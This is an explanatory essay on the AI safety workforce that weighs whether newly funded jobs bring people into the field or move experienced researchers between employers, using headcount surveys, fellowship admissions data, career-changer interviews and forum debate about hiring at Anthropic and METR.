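# Do new AI safety jobs add researchers or move existing ones between employers?

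## How many people work on AI safety, and what counts as adding one

AI safety is the field that tries to understand and reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as criminals using a model to break into computer networks or a future system escaping its developers' control. AI safety work here means paid work done mainly for that purpose. Much of it is technical. Researchers study what happens inside a model (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations) or look for training methods that make a model do what its developers intend (alignment). Other people work on policy by drafting rules for AI companies, advising governments or campaigning.

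Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, pay their own safety staff. Taxpayers fund government institutes that test and study advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Universities house some research groups. Nonprofits rely on donors, who now give far more than they used to. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Longview, which advises philanthropists, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to a footnote in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. One research nonprofit, FAR.AI, has raised over $30 million, more than half the upper end of Ord's estimate, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. These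 sums are rough. Manifund warns that many of the numbers in its bulletin are best guesses and that some money may appear twice, once for the donor and once for the body that passes it on.

Hiring grew along with funding. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, runs a job board for people who want to work on problems such as AI safety. Its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) describes a rise in AI-related postings throughout 2023, a plateau in 2024 and a record in January 2025. But a rise in postings doesn't necessarily mean more researchers, because employers also advertise jobs to replace researchers who leave.

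### Entrants, transfers, relabelling and net additions

An entrant is a hire who has not worked on AI safety before, such as Ana, a hypothetical engineer who leaves a bank, where she wrote fraud-detection software, to test language models for a government institute. A transfer is a hire who already worked on AI safety for another employer, such as Ben, a hypothetical researcher who leaves a frontier lab's alignment team for a new nonprofit. Ben's move adds a researcher to the nonprofit but removes one from the lab, so whether the field grows depends on whether the lab replaces him, and with whom.

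Relabelling means counting someone as new to AI safety because their existing work is now called AI safety. For example, Chloe has spent six years at a university looking for images that fool image-recognition software. Her department renames her group the AI Safety Lab, and the next survey of the field counts her as new, although her work hasn't changed.

Net addition is harder to observe. It is the number of extra people who work on AI safety because new jobs were created, so measuring it requires knowing how many would have worked on it anyway. Suppose Dev finishes a physics doctorate and takes a newly created post at a nonprofit. If he would otherwise have gone into finance, the net addition is one. If a second nonprofit was about to hire him and now leaves its own post empty, the net addition is zero. Dev is an entrant in both cases, so even a perfect record of where every hire came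 from would not show how many people the new jobs added.

### McAleese's two counts

The most detailed public totals come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). They are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so several part-time workers may count as one FTE. In 2022, McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 FTEs, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. In 2025, he estimated about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

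He lists organisations and estimates a staff number for each. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, he explained that he used Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool from Google, to find organisations and then visited their websites himself. For the staff numbers, he looked at team pages, LinkedIn, and what each organisation had published and who had worked on it. The final figure for each was, in his words, "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organisations, three of which had closed by 2025, and more than half of them have five people or fewer. A few large entries make up much of the total, including AISI with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR, a nonprofit that tests models, with 31.

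Readers argued that McAleese's count was too low in some places and too high in others. One academic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that McAleese had estimated the number of people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out researchers in university departments or companies who do the same work under another name. McAleese agreed. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 FTEs on the non-technical list, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated the centre's FTEs.

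The estimate probably misses the most people at the frontier labs. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety staff, OpenAI 15 and Anthropic 40, but one commenter thought Google DeepMind had more than 40. McAleese replied that he had relied partly on the labs' research agendas and papers, that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that his numbers could be too low because the companies had grown so fast. His count also leaves out people who work on safety part of the time, and a large company may have many of them.

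The non-technical total needs more caution than the technical one. It went from 100 to 500 in three years, or about 71% growth a year, but McAleese's own fitted model for those organisations gives about 30%. The table under his post helps explain the gap. It lists 45 non-technical organisations with 489 staff, 294 of them at organisations that already existed in 2022. Either these organisations nearly tripled in size or, more plausibly, McAleese used a broader definition of the field in 2025. His 2025 list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both work on AI and society in general. McAleese also points out that 45 researchers had the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and that over 300 have it now. He takes this as evidence of growth. Some of the increase surely reflects growth, but researchers choose their own tags and can add one at any time.

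### Why 26% a year is not 21%

Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600 in three years, which works out to 26% a year. McAleese reports 21% a year, but the two rates cover different periods and are based on different lists.

The 26% comes from comparing the 2022 and 2025 surveys. By 2025 McAleese had found more organisations than he knew of in 2022, including some that already existed then, so part of the apparent growth comes from better searching. The 21% comes from a curve he fitted to yearly totals from 2010 to 2025, built from the 2025 list. He had no past staff numbers for these organisations, so he assumed each had always been its 2025 size. For example, Google DeepMind opened in 2010 and has 30 safety researchers on the 2025 list, so he counted 30 there in 2010 as well. This assumption makes the early totals too high and the curve too flat.

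The assumption strongly affects the estimated growth rate. The list gives 50 technical FTEs for 2010 and 604 for 2025, an average increase of about 18% a year. If DeepMind is counted as having one safety researcher in 2010 instead of 30, the rate becomes 25%.

Adding up the figures for the organisations on the same list that existed by 2022 gives a total of 386 for that year, well above the 300 that McAleese estimated at the time.

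| Technical staff | Start | End | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey against 2025 survey | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 26% |
| McAleese's curve through the 2025 list | 2010 | 2025 | 21% |
| 2025 list, read back to 2022 | 386 (2022) | 604 (2025) | 16% |

One commenter, who remembered the field in 2015, guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese conceded that his figure of about 50 was too high. Another observed that McAleese's revisions always went upward. In 2022 he estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and in 2025 he raised that to more than 100. This commenter reasoned that if every survey finds people who had already been working for years, the present count may be too low by 50 to 100%. That correction is probably too large. McAleese explained that his earlier model assumed each organisation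 started with one person and grew linearly, so switching to constant staffing would have raised the old totals even if he had found nobody new.

The assumption of constant staffing has a worse consequence for the question of transfers, because it can count them as growth. Suppose Ben moved from a lab founded in 2016 to a nonprofit founded in 2024. The 2025 list no longer includes him in the lab's staff, so McAleese's assumption removes him from the lab's count in every year back to 2016. He is then counted at the nonprofit from 2024, and the curve rises by one that year even though nobody has joined the field.

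OpenAI is a real example of the first half of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) and that only about 16 remained. McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI is close to the number who stayed. But his yearly totals also count 15 people at OpenAI before the departures, when Kokotajlo said there were about 30, and they count anyone who left for a newly founded safety group as an addition. Comparing 300 with 600 avoids this error because each survey counts people where they worked at the time. The cruder rate from that comparison is therefore the better guide here, though wider searching has inflated it by an unknown amount.

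### Counts from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a field-wide count for 2026 based on a list of organisations. The closest is an article Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) wrote for 80,000 Hours in February, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. She cites the figure of 1,100, says it may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, and puts the true number at "a few thousand", without showing how she reached that estimate. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an undated comment on his newsletter that the organisation had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with a strong record of accurate predictions), but had not published them. From his own knowledge of the employers, he was confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals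 their makers did not intend. These figures are not evidence of another tripling since McAleese's count, because they use a wider definition and most of the extra people may have been in their jobs for years.

Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who reported the count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) after the companies declined to tell her how many safety staff they had. According to the full column, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again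 gave no numbers. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function".

McAleese's lists, technical and non-technical together, have 105 people at the first three of those companies and none at xAI. Replacing those 105 with Glass.ai's 373 raises his total for 2025 from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400. But the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Glass.ai included people who keep systems secure or stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, along with fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty schemes, which pay for reports of flaws. The estimates were also made about half a year apart. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap comes from definitions, hiring in that period or McAleese's undercount. Anthropic's reply adds to the difficulty, because a company that regards safety as part of every team's job can report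 more safety staff without hiring anyone.

### Could the pool be fixed?

If new jobs had only moved a fixed set of researchers between employers, the roughly 600 technical people in the field in 2025 would already have been there in 2022, and McAleese's survey that year would have missed half of them. That figure of half assumes that his later survey missed almost nobody, since the earlier survey must also have missed anyone the later one did. Commenters were finding omissions in the later survey within days.

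Of the technical staff on the 2025 list, 243 work at organisations that opened in 2023 or later. If they had all come from a fixed pool, the older employers would have shrunk by about 240 between them. OpenAI's loss of 14 or so in 2024 is a small part of that, and Anthropic, the largest of the older employers on the list, was growing fast. Relabelling could account for some of the 243, and probably for a good deal more on the non-technical side. But the pool could have stayed fixed only if relabelling accounted for nearly all of the 243, which is hard to believe.

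There were also many people outside the field who might have joined it. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026. McAleese's worldwide total for technical AI safety is about 0.1% of that. The estimate doesn't show how many of the 519,000 could do useful safety research or would want to.

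So the field has very probably grown. But a headcount does not show which of the people counted were already working on AI safety three years earlier, or whether the new jobs brought anyone into the field. Interest in AI surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and some people may have decided to work on AI risks before there were jobs for them. Funders and employers may then have created jobs because good applicants were waiting, and McAleese's totals cannot distinguish this from growth caused by the new jobs.

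## The view that new jobs bring in new people

According to this view, many capable people outside AI safety want to work in it but can't because employers have too few posts. Each additional post that a funder or government pays for therefore adds a researcher who would otherwise have stayed at a bank or a software company.

A new job can bring someone into the field even if the new employer hires a person who already works in it. Suppose a new nonprofit hires Ben from his frontier lab. If the lab then gives his old job to Ana, the engineer from the bank, the new post has still added one person. So evidence that new organisations recruit from old ones isn't enough to refute the view. The view fails if nobody fills Ben's old job, if employers don't think the people outside the field are good enough to hire, or if those people would have joined it anyway.

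### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued for this view in detail in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023). He had recently founded Apollo Research, a safety research organisation in London, and warned readers that the piece was "certainly biased".

Apollo was in a hiring round at the time, and Hobbhahn thought that far more applicants met a reasonable bar than it could hire, enough to staff a handful of new organisations. Many of them could have joined companies like Google or Meta, or already worked there. He thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the training programmes for newcomers were also turning away people whom somebody should have hired. The usual alternative was independent research on a grant, but he believed that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take that risk.

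Hobbhahn's best guess was that the available talent exceeded the number of places by a factor of 2 to 20. The lower figure counts people who could contribute something useful within a month of being hired, and the higher one includes people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He said he had no solid method for these numbers, which came from applications he had seen and conversations with other people who were hiring. Such evidence can easily count one person several times, for example when Apollo, Anthropic and Redwood all reject the same good engineer.

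Hobbhahn also argued that new organisations would do the field little harm, because most of their staff would otherwise have been unable to contribute and could take what they had learned elsewhere if the organisation failed. Some people worried that new organisations would keep researchers who could do more at a frontier lab. Hobbhahn answered that the labs had more money, status and computing power, and could probably hire away anyone they wanted. That is a good answer, but it also means that a new nonprofit may keep losing the people it trains, in which case it adds to the field only if it keeps replacing them with newcomers.

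One of his observations counts against his own argument. He wrote that employers in most industries expect new staff to contribute little for the first couple of months and treat the training as an investment, while AI safety organisations could hire people who were useful from the first day. He called this a bad sign for the field, and it probably was. But an employer who can hire such people has good reason to give a new post to someone who already does safety research.

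Hobbhahn wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years because he thought solving alignment might take as many people as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. McAleese's two surveys show the number of technical staff doubling between 2022 and 2025, whereas Hobbhahn's pace would have meant about thirtyfold growth. Money was one limit. A senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, replied under Hobbhahn's post that it wanted to spend more on the field, but that a reader who tried to start an organisation would not necessarily find it easy to get funding from Open Philanthropy.

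### Who founded the new organisations

People did start new organisations, and many of the founders came from MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers do research under an experienced mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. According to *Apply to MATS 9.0*, 10% of the people who finished the programme before 2025 have co-founded an active AI safety or security organisation. One of them, Hobbhahn, says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." Another, Jesse Hoogland, runs Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training, a subject he became interested in as a fellow.

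Neither founder is clearly an entrant or a transfer. A fellowship and the job that follows it are better seen as together bringing a person into AI safety, since many fellows would presumably have left the field if nobody had offered them a job afterwards. Counting a few months on a fellowship as earlier work on AI safety seems wrong, because a nonprofit that hired only former fellows would then have hired no entrants, even if all of them had been physics students a year before.

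The founders' careers don't show where their first employees had worked. Hobbhahn's remark about engineers from Google and Meta was about applicants to Apollo, and he made it before he had finished choosing among them. Apollo also had experienced people nearby. When Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* profiled Hobbhahn in autumn 2023, Apollo shared an office in Whitechapel with several other AI safety teams. The magazine called Hobbhahn, then 27, one of the field's leaders, so newcomers could evidently rise quickly.

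In the 2023 post, Hobbhahn said he wanted at least half of MATS fellows to be hired immediately after the programme, and that the field was not even close to that. MATS now says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field, although that figure can include people who took a long time to find a job.

### How long the queue is

In summer 2022, the first time MATS took open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application.

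The most detailed figures are for MATS's tenth cohort, in summer 2026. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis on a website that isn't MATS's own, reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers (5.7%). MATS confirms that the cohort has 120 fellows and 100 mentors but gives no number of applicants. The figure of 2,203 is believable, because MATS says in its advice to applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, and the previous summer's cohort had a similar number of applicants. That cohort had 98 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, which at an acceptance rate of 4.3% implies about 2,300 applicants.

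It also suggests that the number of applicants per cohort was roughly flat between the two summers. But MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and people who would once have applied in summer can now apply in autumn, so interest may still be growing.

A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar, and about 90% of the 2,203 passed. MATS then scored those who passed and sent 804 to the mentors, who invited some to interviews or work tests and ranked the ones they wanted.

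| MATS, summer 2026 | People | People per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 17.5 |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 6.4 |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 4.1 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 1.5 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 1 |

These ratios are a rough check on Hobbhahn's guess of 2 to 20, although he was writing about jobs, three years earlier. A factor of 20 is more than everyone who applied. Counting only the people a mentor wanted to work with, the factor is 1.5, since 63 people went on the waiting list. That is probably too low, because a mentor who can take two fellows has little reason to rank ten. A factor of about 4, which counts the people mentors thought worth a closer look, seems a reasonable upper guess for this programme. So there are more credible applicants than places, but far fewer than the raw number of applications suggests.

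Adding up the applicants to different programmes would exaggerate it further, because people apply to several fellowships at once and reapply to the same one. MATS encourages reapplying and says it routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times. Some applicants may already work on AI safety, or would do so without a fellowship. Like Dev, the physicist with two possible employers, they would add nobody to the field by getting in.

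MATS isn't unusually hard to get into. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published writing on hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. That figure comes from its author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. The review also projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Even if many of them go back to a degree or an old job, employers will have plenty of newcomers with some training to choose from.

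But the review also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. If the only problem were too few places, those programmes would be full.

### Career changers with 15 years of experience

Many of the people trying to enter AI safety are not recent graduates. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026) describes starting to look for work in the field after a career as a freelance web designer. Her interest was not prompted by a job advertisement. In late 2025 she was worried about what AI was doing to her profession, and a recommendation algorithm showed her a video about AI 2027, a scenario of how very advanced AI might arrive.

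In 2026, a small independent project interviewed 18 people changing careers into AI safety, along with 7 leaders of organisations and recruiters. The career changers had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law, government, healthcare and communications. Thirteen called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had attempted. The interviewers compared the accounts by theme. Most of the career changers had volunteered after reading the project's first article, which was about how hard it is to enter the field in operations and management roles, so people who had struggled were more likely to take part. The sample also mixes people who had found work with people who were still looking. The interviews can therefore help identify obstacles to entering the field, but they can't be used to estimate how common those obstacles are.

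Slow and cautious hiring was one obstacle. One person applying for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Interviewees also came across employers who said openly that they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Seven of the 18 eventually felt unable to keep trying. At least three had already left secure, well-paid jobs to make the move.

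Another obstacle was that employers and candidates had trouble understanding each other. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that depended on whether a candidate had attended the right events or programmes and knew the field's vocabulary. Three organisations found it hard to judge qualifications from elsewhere, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. Commenting on the interviews, a public-health specialist with more than twenty years' experience, mostly in government, said several people had told her former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. She pointed out that public-health staff constantly have to make decisions with too little information.

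In an earlier round of the same project, seven people who helped run AI safety organisations described how they hired. Personal connections were the most common route into operations jobs, so an outsider with the right skills can lose the job to someone an employee already knows.

These accounts are hard to reconcile with the view that there are too few posts. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet interviewees also reported that posts in the field stay open for months. Opening a second post wouldn't help an employer that still hasn't filled the first despite having 670 applicants. For jobs like these, faster hiring, or employers who could recognise a good civil servant, would probably bring in more people than extra money for salaries.

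Most of this evidence concerns operations, management and communications, and may not carry over to research. Within operations, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can usually hire lawyers and finance staff from outside the field, while jobs such as running a programme often go to people who already know the field. A new post for an accountant may therefore be quite likely to bring in an outsider, but it adds a researcher only indirectly, if at all, by freeing someone who was doing the accounts to do research.

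### Are the people in the queue good enough?

The obvious explanation for why employers turn so many people away is that most applicants aren't good enough. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. If that is right, a new post either stays empty or goes to someone who already works in the field, however many people apply.

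The review calls this evidence anecdotal, and other anecdotes suggest the opposite. One hiring manager in the 2026 interviews routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to go further. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argued that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants can take the best one and turn away many who are about as good, some of whom eventually give up and find work elsewhere. These accounts may all be accurate, because far fewer candidates can turn out to be suitable than look suitable on paper. Another organisation in the interviews gave work trials to candidates with impressive operations experience and found that they did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well.

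That last case also supports the usual reply to the objection, which is that if employers can't tell from an application who will do well, some of the people they reject would have done as well as the people they hired. MATS has unusually good data on this, because mentors rate fellows during the programme and those ratings can be compared with the fellows' applications. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, from the same unsigned set of analyses as the admission figures, made this comparison for three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. (The analysis summarises this as less than 25%, but two of its three figures are higher.) It concludes that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

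A standard coding test did even worse. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an overview of the same analyses, finds that applicants with higher scores were clearly more likely to get in, but among the fellows the scores had practically no relation to mentors' ratings. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues report a similar result in medicine. Their paper *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* uses data on 4,659 alumni of programmes that train doctors to be researchers. It finds that measures such as grades and admission-test scores predicted neither performance in the programme nor later research effort.

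These results support the view less strongly than they seem to, because both studies follow only people who got in, and nobody rated the work of those who didn't. Selection could screen out weak applicants well even if it can't predict which of the people admitted will do best. Mentors' ratings are also rough. The overview finds that a mentor who rates a fellow highly on one quality tends to rate them highly on all of them, so even a perfect application form could not predict the ratings very well.

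The evidence that selection is noisy supports a modest version of the view. Applicants who just missed a place at MATS are probably about as good as those who just got one, so a programme or employer that made somewhat more offers could expect people of similar quality. There is no evidence in the data that this is also true of the roughly 1,400 who dropped out of the process before a mentor saw them. Hobbhahn's plan to multiply the field by ten would have needed many people from that far down the list.

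Hobbhahn anticipated one form of the objection, that a few exceptional people do most of the valuable research and already have jobs. He replied that nobody can reliably tell in advance who will be exceptional, so it is better to bet on more people. The MATS data partly support this, at least for applicants near the top. But each additional person also takes up a supervisor's time, which his reply doesn't address.

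Even if the people who just missed out are good, they may have entered the field by another route. MATS could find out by asking the 63 people on its 2026 waiting list what they are doing a year later. If most of those who never got a place are working on AI safety anyway, giving them places would have added few people to the field.

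## The view that new jobs move the same experienced people

A new safety organisation that wants results within a year can't hire only people who have just finished a fellowship. It also needs someone who can choose the projects, knows which methods other groups have tried and notices when a junior colleague's exciting result comes from a bug. Some people in the field think that few researchers can do this and that nearly all of them already have jobs in AI safety. If so, an employer can fill a new senior post only by hiring someone from another AI safety job.

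Part of the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is to check frontier labs' arguments that their models are safe. These arguments increasingly depend on details of how the labs trained the models. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR says it therefore has to compete with the labs to hire people who might otherwise work at one.

Suppose a nonprofit creates a research lead post and hires Ben from his frontier lab. The lab wants a replacement with a similar record, so it recruits Farah from a university group. The university can't find anyone comparable and leaves her post empty. Two people have changed jobs, and the field has as many researchers as before. Ana, the engineer from the bank, might have liked Ben's old job, but according to this view she couldn't have done it yet.

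The claim is only about experienced AI safety researchers. It is compatible with the large number of applicants to MATS and the growth in McAleese's headcounts, because a field can add hundreds of junior researchers while its employers hire the same senior people from one another. It conflicts with Hobbhahn's case for more organisations only over jobs that either a junior or a senior researcher could fill, so the extent of the conflict depends on how much experience a typical new job needs.

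### Thirty researchers at Anthropic

The most specific public argument about this took place in the replies to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In February 2026 Anthropic, where Karnofsky works, replaced its responsible scaling policy, the company's rules about which safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The post defended the change and was about the company's promises, so hiring came up only in the replies.

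Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that most of the field's resources over the previous three years had gone into one plan, in which organisations like METR and Apollo would measure what models could do and companies would commit to safeguards that depended on the results. Another commenter thought "most" was an overstatement, since Redwood and others had kept working on ways to understand or reduce misalignment. Habryka then put the share at around 60% of talent and funding, leaving out work inside the labs, but this was his impression and he gave no data. The figure also doesn't measure moves between employers, because it would include a researcher who switched from interpretability to evaluations while staying in the same organisation.

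Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, objected to the suggestion that METR had used up much of the field's experienced technical talent. For contrast, she listed 30 people at Anthropic who had already spent years on technical safety elsewhere. She said 21 had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other 9 had worked full-time on safety in universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there were probably about 30 more whom she was unsure about or who were less clear examples.

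Another commenter agreed with Barnes that METR had not significantly reduced the supply of people for technical safety work, but said that Anthropic had a "massive negative" effect on it. They thought Google DeepMind's effect was probably moderate, and partly offset because many people prefer to live in London. The reasoning seems to be that employers in California could not have hired those people anyway. That offset is presumably smaller now that AISI and Apollo also hire in London.

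Thirty people is a lot for one company to have taken from a field in which McAleese counted 300 technical staff in 2022. But Barnes was looking for examples of transfers, so we can't tell from her list what share of Anthropic's safety staff came that way. Thirty would be about a quarter of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at the company, and doubling the number to allow for her uncertain cases would make it about half. These fractions are rough, because some of the people on her list may not be among the 119. Barnes was also working from memory. She has been in AI safety since at least 2019, so she would easily recall colleagues from those years but may never have heard of an engineer who joined Anthropic from a bank.

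Barnes didn't say when the 30 moved, which matters because the question is about jobs created since 2023. At least six of the 21 from OpenAI or Google DeepMind left OpenAI around the time of Anthropic's founding in 2021, so the recent growth in hiring can't have caused their moves. One of the six, Chris Olah, had led OpenAI's interpretability team. Another, Jared Kaplan, seems to have been a consultant to OpenAI and may be one of the errors Barnes expected.

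A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic still works at a frontier lab, so the 21 moves of this kind did not reduce the labs' combined staff. The other nine researchers left universities and nonprofits to join a lab. All 30 may still be doing safety research, but those nine are the greater loss for anyone who wants outsiders to be able to check the labs' work.

Habryka also guessed that the people who had joined labs to work on policies like Anthropic's were now very unlikely to leave. This would count against the view that new jobs are filled by people leaving existing ones. If experienced people at labs won't move, a new nonprofit has to fill its senior posts from another nonprofit or a university, hire someone less experienced, or leave the posts empty.

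### Did METR hire 2 people from the field or 15?

Barnes claimed that only two or three of METR's current employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. She said she kept track of this when hiring because she didn't want to pull people away from other good work. She had first made a broader claim, which she corrected as an overstatement after another commenter challenged it.

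That commenter went through METR's staff list and recognised about half the names. They named 14 people, including Barnes, and said all of them had been around AI safety for four to eight years and would probably have been working on a related project if METR hadn't hired them. That is too long for at least two of the 14, who got involved in 2023 according to the commenter's own descriptions.

Barnes answered name by name. METR had hired Hjalmar Wijk partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. He had never held a full-time safety job, although he had been a summer fellow at two AI safety research institutes. Nikola Jurkovic had come straight from an undergraduate degree, during which he had worked as a research assistant on AI safety projects. Barnes hadn't been counting Ajeya Cotra, who came from making AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, but accepted that counting her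 was reasonable. She added David Rein, whom the commenter had missed and whom she considered the clearest example. Sorting these 15 people by her answers gives very different totals.

| What counts as earlier work on AI safety | METR staff |
|---|---|
| Full-time technical safety work, clear cases only | 2 |
| The same, with less typical and uncertain cases | 5 |
| Any paid job mainly about AI risk, including policy and grantmaking | 6 to 8 |
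| Any earlier involvement in the field, including as a student | 15 |

McAleese counted 31 technical staff at METR in 2025, so the share who were transfers ranges from well under a tenth to about half, depending on the definition. The third row is closest to what transfer means here, and by that definition the share is roughly a fifth to a quarter. The true share could be higher, because the commenter expected to find more familiar people among the remaining names, but Barnes presumably knows where her staff came from.

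Barnes is herself one of the transfers. METR's profile *Beth Barnes* says she worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, where she evaluated techniques for supervising advanced models. A founder without such a background would be hard to find for an organisation like METR. A new nonprofit may well need two or three experienced people at the start and then be able to train many of its other staff.

The 15 in the last row still matter, because the commenter's main point holds even after Barnes's corrections. Wijk and Jurkovic were entrants in the sense that METR did not hire them away from another safety employer. But people who have already spent summers or student years on AI safety are likely to look for a job in it, and another organisation might have hired them soon afterwards, so like Dev, the physicist, they may not be net additions. METR can also compete with frontier labs for talent while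 employing few people who had full-time safety jobs before, because it can hire people before a lab does.

Barnes partly answered this too. She said that more than one of the people on the list had few other options at the time for personal reasons, comparable to a health problem or being unable to move. Hiring someone in that position takes little away from other employers and may keep an experienced person in the field. She reasonably declined to give details, so nobody else can check how many of the 15 this applies to.

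The participants also disagreed about which experienced people are scarce. Barnes had assumed that her critics were worried about technical researchers, since most of METR's jobs are technical. Habryka replied that he thought generalists, entrepreneurs and good communicators were more valuable at the margin. The commenter who had listed METR's staff agreed, and thought many of those staff had more potential to do good than most of the researchers on the Anthropic list. Barnes said that she didn't consider technical talent vastly more important either. She suggested that if the field lacks generalists, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably employs more of them than METR does.

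Funders lose some of these experienced people. Four of the 14 METR staff had worked for organisations that give money to AI safety, and Joe Carlsmith has left Open Philanthropy, where he worked on AI risk, for Anthropic. Such moves can slow the field's growth if the people leaving decide which new organisations get money, even though no laboratory loses a researcher.

### How often people move between labs

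Barnes's list covers one destination and relies on one person's memory. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, used broader employment data to study moves between labs. Its 2025 report found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

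These figures cover all engineers, most of whom don't work on safety. They also show only the direction of movement between two companies, not how many people moved. If Anthropic hired 500 engineers in a year, 40 of them from OpenAI, and lost 5 to OpenAI, the ratio would be eight to one even though 92% of its new engineers came from elsewhere.

The same report suggests that the labs weren't taking most of one another's staff. Google DeepMind still employed 78% of the people it had hired over the previous two years, almost as many as Anthropic with 80%, so at most 22% of DeepMind's recent hires could have left for Anthropic. OpenAI had kept 67%, a little more than Meta with 64%. A company can lose far more people to one rival than it hires from it and still keep most of its staff.

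The ratio for safety researchers may be even more lopsided. Nolan reports that Anthropic's commitment to safety appears to have attracted some leading engineers, and people who work on safety presumably care about it more than most. Some commenters on Karnofsky's post said that people had made career decisions because they believed Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had relied on such a promise. Nobody seems to have published a count of safety staff moving in each direction.

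Jan Leike made the best-known move by a safety researcher when he left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. As he left, he criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. His case partly fits the view, since an experienced researcher moved from one lab to another. But Anthropic's job didn't necessarily create the vacancy at OpenAI. Someone that unhappy with an employer might have resigned anyway, in which case the new job would have kept him at a frontier lab, or even in the field. A list of transfers doesn't show which researchers a new employer lured away and which were already leaving.

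New companies don't necessarily rely on a single rival for staff either. By early 2025, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had built a team of about 60 for her start-up, Thinking Machines. Although she knew OpenAI's staff unusually well, only 20 of the team, about a third, came from there, according to sources cited by Nolan. The others may have come from other labs, and Thinking Machines isn't a safety organisation.

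In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described the leading companies as "hiring from the same small pool of researchers". Its examples include John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who left Google for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who left Google for OpenAI. Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

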